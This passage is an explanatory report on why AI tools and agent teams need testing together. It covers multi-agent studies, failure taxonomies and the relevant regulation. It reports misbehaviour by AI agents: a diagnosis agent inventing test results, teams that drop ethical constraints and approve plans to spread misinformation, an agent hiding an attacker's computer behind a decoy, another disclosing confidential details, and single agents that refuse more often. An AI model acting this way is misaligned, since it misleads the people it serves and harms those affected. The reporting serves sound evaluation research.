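Sites without the tools provide a baseline for measuring the tools' combined effect, which can be smaller than expected from separate tests. If ten tools each raise output by 2% when tested alone, a manager might expect a combined gain of about 22%. If output is only 9% higher at sites with all ten than at sites with none, either the tools interfere with each other or their benefits overlap.

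The comparison fails if the tools also affect the sites that don't use them. A phone cell without xApps still receives interference from a neighbouring cell where an xApp has raised the power. The operator can reduce the problem by turning the tools on or off for whole districts, but it then has fewer independent sites to compare.

### Evidence that interactions are often small

Companies that run large websites often make many changes at once, and their experience suggests that the changes rarely interact. In *A/B Interactions: A Call to Relax*, Microsoft's experimentation team studied four of the company's products, each with hundreds of A/B tests running at once on millions of users. For each product, they picked a day and checked every pair of tests to see whether the effect of one depended on the other. With so many comparisons, some would look significant by chance, so they checked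 whether there were more such results than chance would produce. They found very few real interactions and concluded that teams seldom need to keep their tests apart.

The evidence is strong for the kind of change Microsoft studied. Most website tests alter one feature slightly, and two changes that each shift an indicator by half a percent will rarely interact strongly. The changes also don't respond to each other, as a new button stays where it is when another team changes the search results.

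Experimenters also try to keep apart the tests most likely to clash. If one test turns a page's text blue and another turns the background blue, users who get both changes can't read the page. In 2010, engineers at Google described a system that sorts settings into layers and never puts a user in two tests from the same layer. This prevents two tests from changing the same setting for the same person. Such precautions leave fewer interactions for a later survey to find.

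Microsoft's finding should therefore apply to tools that change different things, have small effects and do not react to one another, such as an agent that answers customers' questions and another that files invoices. It is unreliable for two controllers that set the same parameter or respond to the same indicator. The throughput and energy xApps, the two server-farm programs and the booksellers' pricing rules all interacted strongly, and a conflict graph or sign test would have identified each pair in advance. An operator can reasonably limit joint testing to pairs like these.

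### A clinical team built from the best parts

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether the best individual components make the best system. They used the records of 2,400 patients who had abdominal pain and one of four conditions: appendicitis, pancreatitis, gallbladder inflammation (cholecystitis) or diverticulitis. They split diagnosis into three jobs: ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results, and naming the disease.

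After setting aside 20 cases to develop the instructions, they used 1,190 to choose components. Eight language models each did all three jobs, and the researchers picked the best at each one for a team they called Best of Breed. They then compared this team with 25 other teams and the eight single models on the remaining 1,190 cases. These are the results for Best of Breed and the most accurate team:

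| | Best of Breed | Most accurate team |
|---|---|---|
| Orders tests | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Interprets laboratory results | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Names the disease | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
| Correct diagnoses | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Stopped ordering tests too early | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Diagnosis agent tried to order tests itself | 13.9% | 0.8% |
| Diagnosis agent invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |

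Best of Breed was more accurate than only two of the 25 other teams and one of the eight single models. Yet it beat most of them on the indicators for ordering tests and reading results.

The gap of almost 10 points probably overstates the penalty. The researchers picked the most accurate of 25 teams using the same cases they used for the comparison, so that team probably owed part of its lead to luck. Teams in which two agents shared a model are a fairer comparison. Their median accuracy was 74.8%, still 7 points higher than Best of Breed's.

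One cause was a poor indicator for choosing the agent that orders tests. The researchers divided the share of recommended kinds of test each candidate covered by the number of tests it ordered, then chose the candidate with the highest ratio. This was GPT-4o, with a ratio of 0.107 and coverage of 64%, or about six tests per patient. The ratio rewards an agent for stopping early, even if it leaves out the scan that would settle the diagnosis. Across all the systems, the ratio had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06).

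The handover between agents was another cause. The researchers had judged Gemini's diagnoses when it chose its own tests and could ask for more. In the team, it had to use the tests GPT-4o had ordered and could not request others. It tried to order tests anyway in 165 cases, and it also made up results in 165 cases.

Bedi and colleagues suggest that models from different developers communicate in different styles and lose information when they pass work to one another. Teams with three different models had a lower median accuracy, 71.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Best of Breed also uses a different model from the most accurate team in all three jobs, so comparing the two teams cannot show which pairing failed. Swapping one agent at a time and calculating the interactions between agents would give a clearer answer.

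All three agents were working towards a correct diagnosis, so this was mainly a failure of information and measurement. A price or priority rule would not have fixed it, but letting the diagnosis agent request another test might have. The models are old by the standards of late 2026 and every patient came from one hospital, so the error rates may not apply to present systems. The study still gives good reason to test a team of agents on its final result before using it.

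### Teams that drop a constraint

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, compared single agents with teams built from the same model. All the agents in a team had different roles but one common goal. The 12 tasks each set a business goal against an ethical one:

- **Consultancy (ten tasks):** write a business proposal in a situation based on a US federal enforcement case, such as a bank that wants higher profits from consumer loans.
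- **News (one task):** write software that recommends the articles likely to get the most views, when false articles tend to get more.
- **Intensive care (one task):** write software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

An AI grader scored the proposals for business value using a consulting-competition rubric, and for ethics using the principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The researchers scored the software by running it. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average did better on the business goal and worse on ethics.

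The loan task had one of the largest gaps between the single agent and the team. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, according to Shen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. The single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers, calling it predatory lending, and proposed financial-health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

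Single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores. But when the researchers removed all refusals, 78% of the difference in ethics scores remained. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also gave the teams lower scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

The transcripts suggest two causes. A manager agent split the work into narrow jobs, and any constraint it left out of a job's instructions tended to disappear. Agents working on financial projections or web searches did not consider ethics, while agents with broader roles raised concerns. Other agents then ignored those concerns and stopped emailing the agents that had raised them. In the software tasks, agents approved one another's work without checking it against their own. One agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved another agent's plan to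 recommend as much misinformation as possible.

The first cause resembles an externality, in which the harm from a decision falls on someone else. The general agents had no opposing goals until the manager divided the task among them. The division made them single-purpose, and most received objectives that covered the business side of a trade-off but left out the people affected.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5, and calculated an interaction between the model and the team structure. It measures how much of the gap between teams and single agents the newer model removed:

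| Tasks | Team's ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Interaction | Team's ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| News | −0.142 | 0.000 | −0.142 |
| Intensive care | −0.154 | +0.147 | −0.007 |

The gap almost vanished in two settings. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, though one scored poorly on ethics even when alone, and the other struggled to follow the team's procedures.

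The study is therefore good evidence that testing a single agent is not enough to certify a team, but it does not show that teams generally behave worse. The researchers designed the tasks to bring business and ethics into conflict, and more recent models may handle them differently. The effect depends on both the model and the task, so an operator would have to retest its own team after changing either.

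### Lost information and conflicting goals

Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a widely cited classification of failures in agent teams. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of more than 200 runs from seven systems attributed 41.8% of failures to specification problems, 36.9% to misalignment between agents and 21.3% to poor checking of results. The collection has since grown to 1,642 runs, with a language model assigning the labels.

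"Misalignment between agents" sounds like a conflict of goals, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists conflicting objectives as part of it. But none of the six kinds of failure in the group is a conflict of goals. *LumiMAS* (2025) gives short definitions of most of them, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) publishes rates that it attributes to its own agents' runs:

| Failure | Rate | Main problem |
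|---|---|---|
| Acting differently from one's own reasoning | about 13% | An error within one agent |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Usually an error within one agent |
| Not asking when instructions are unclear | 6.8% | Missing information |
| Restarting the conversation and losing its context | 2.2% | Lost information |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Unused information |
| Withholding information | 0.8% | Information not passed on |

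The first rate is the group's 32.3% minus the other five rates. The last column is an interpretation, and some cases could fit elsewhere. For example, an agent might withhold information because its goal differs from the other agents' goals. But the agents in the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied had a shared task, so the taxonomy provides little evidence about how often agents with opposing goals fail.

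*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies more than 2,500 recorded runs of 488 scenarios in which agents work for different people or organisations. The agents' interests were shared, partly shared or opposed, depending on the scenario. Each agent had private documents and tools and could reach the others only by message.

Many failures again came from missing information. Some agents reported that documents had "not been provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked for them. Whether an agent asked depended mainly on whether its instructions mentioned that another agent had the missing files. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

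Other failures would have happened even with perfect information. In one security scenario, an agent had private instructions to hide which computer an attacker had used. It reported a decoy even after another agent sent it proof of the right one. In a software-release scenario, a security agent marked a package as malicious, but the release agent shipped it anyway. The release team needed a rule letting the security agent block releases.

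A good overall score can hide both kinds of failure. In one scenario, agents for a supplier and a client had to agree on compensation for a service outage. They filed matching settlements of $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential details about the cause of the outage, and it scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that testers should judge each agent against the interests of whoever it represents. A tester inside one company can do this as well as score the overall result, but separate companies may have no overall result that they both want to improve.

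The researchers relied on automated labelling with human checks, and they do not present their results as failure rates. Their examples show that these failures happen, but not how common they are.

### What standards and laws require

If each vendor is responsible only for its own product, there may be no one responsible for testing the products together. Standards and laws have begun to address combinations of systems, but they seldom assign this testing to anyone.

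In mobile networks, the Open RAN specifications require developers to train and validate models offline before deployment (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025, *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*). Conflicts can still arise once the applications, called xApps, run together. The O-RAN Alliance's 2024 report on these conflicts makes recommendations for "further normative work", so it is a basis for later rules and does not bind vendors or operators.

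The Alliance has since studied more kinds of conflict. Its *60 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2025* (2025) includes a first study of conflicts between the policies that the slower controller sends to the faster one. *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) adds a second version of that study and a first report on conflict management for the services that rApps use. These studies and the report, too, offer analysis and recommendations. The Alliance's summaries mention no duty to test a set of applications together before an operator switches them on.

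One mechanism is now in the specifications. *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026) reports improvements to E2 Guidance, a service in the architecture of the near-real-time controller. According to slides from the O-RAN Software Community, which writes open-source software for these networks, an xApp requests guidance from a conflict manager before it acts, and the manager compares the request with those of other xApps. The slides cover only direct conflicts. This guidance can stop two xApps from overwriting each other's settings, but it does not measure whether the whole network performs better with both.

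The EU AI Act goes further for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, has to document how the system interacts with other AI systems and make it as resilient as possible to errors from those interactions. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor it and, "where relevant", analyse its interaction with other AI systems. A company that uses the system has to follow the instructions, monitor how it works and tell the provider about serious problems.

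Each of these duties concerns one provider's system. The Act does not require two providers to test their products together, and it does not expressly require a customer who buys both to do so. But a company that combines several components into one high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name becomes that system's provider. It must then test the whole system, and its suppliers must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs. Whether anyone has to test two tools together can therefore depend on whether the law counts them as one system or two.

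These duties would probably not apply to most of the tools discussed here. Fertiliser advice and line-speed control are not high-risk uses in themselves, though a safety component of an electricity grid would be. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure.

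Singapore's guidance is the most direct about testing combinations, but it is voluntary. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to test agents both individually and together, because new behaviour can emerge when they interact. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), recommends that testers reproduce the tools, filters, memory and outside services the system will have in real use, and examine both the result and the steps that led to it. When the whole system performs poorly, testing its components can help locate the cause. The institute counts a network of collaborating agents as one system, but it does not say who should test two products that a customer bought separately.

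### Why the test usually falls to the operator

The operator is usually the only party that knows which systems run together and what result it wants from them. A vendor cannot test its product alongside every rival's, and it has little reason to look for a problem that may turn out to be its own fault. To test the systems together, the operator must be able to switch each one off, read its logs, run it in a test environment and learn about updates in advance. This requires the vendors' help, which the operator can make a condition of its contracts.

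Testing has to continue as vendors update their products. If ten vendors each release four updates a year, the combination changes every nine days on average. No operator can repeat 25-day tests at that rate. Operators can instead run a short set of checks for every update and save the longer tests for changes to a shared setting or indicator.

A contract also has to say who bears the loss when two sound products work badly together. In the two-by-two example, the answer depends on which one came first. If the factory already had A, adding B lowered the score from 108 to 103, so B appears to have cost 5 points. If it already had B, adding A lowered the score from 106 to 103, so A appears to have cost 3. Averaging each tool's effect over the two orders gives:

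- A: (8 − 3) / 2 = 2.5 points
- B: (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5 points

The two shares add up to the 3 points that the tools gained together. Economists call this division the Shapley value. An exact calculation for ten tools would require the scores of all 1,024 combinations, so a real contract would have to use an estimate or name the party responsible.

Large operators have the resources for this work, but a grower who subscribes to an irrigation tool and a fertiliser tool has neither the plots nor the staff for a two-by-two test. A farm advisory service or growers' association could test the most common pairs of tools on several soils and publish the results. Growers elsewhere would still have to judge how closely those soils and that season's weather matched their own.
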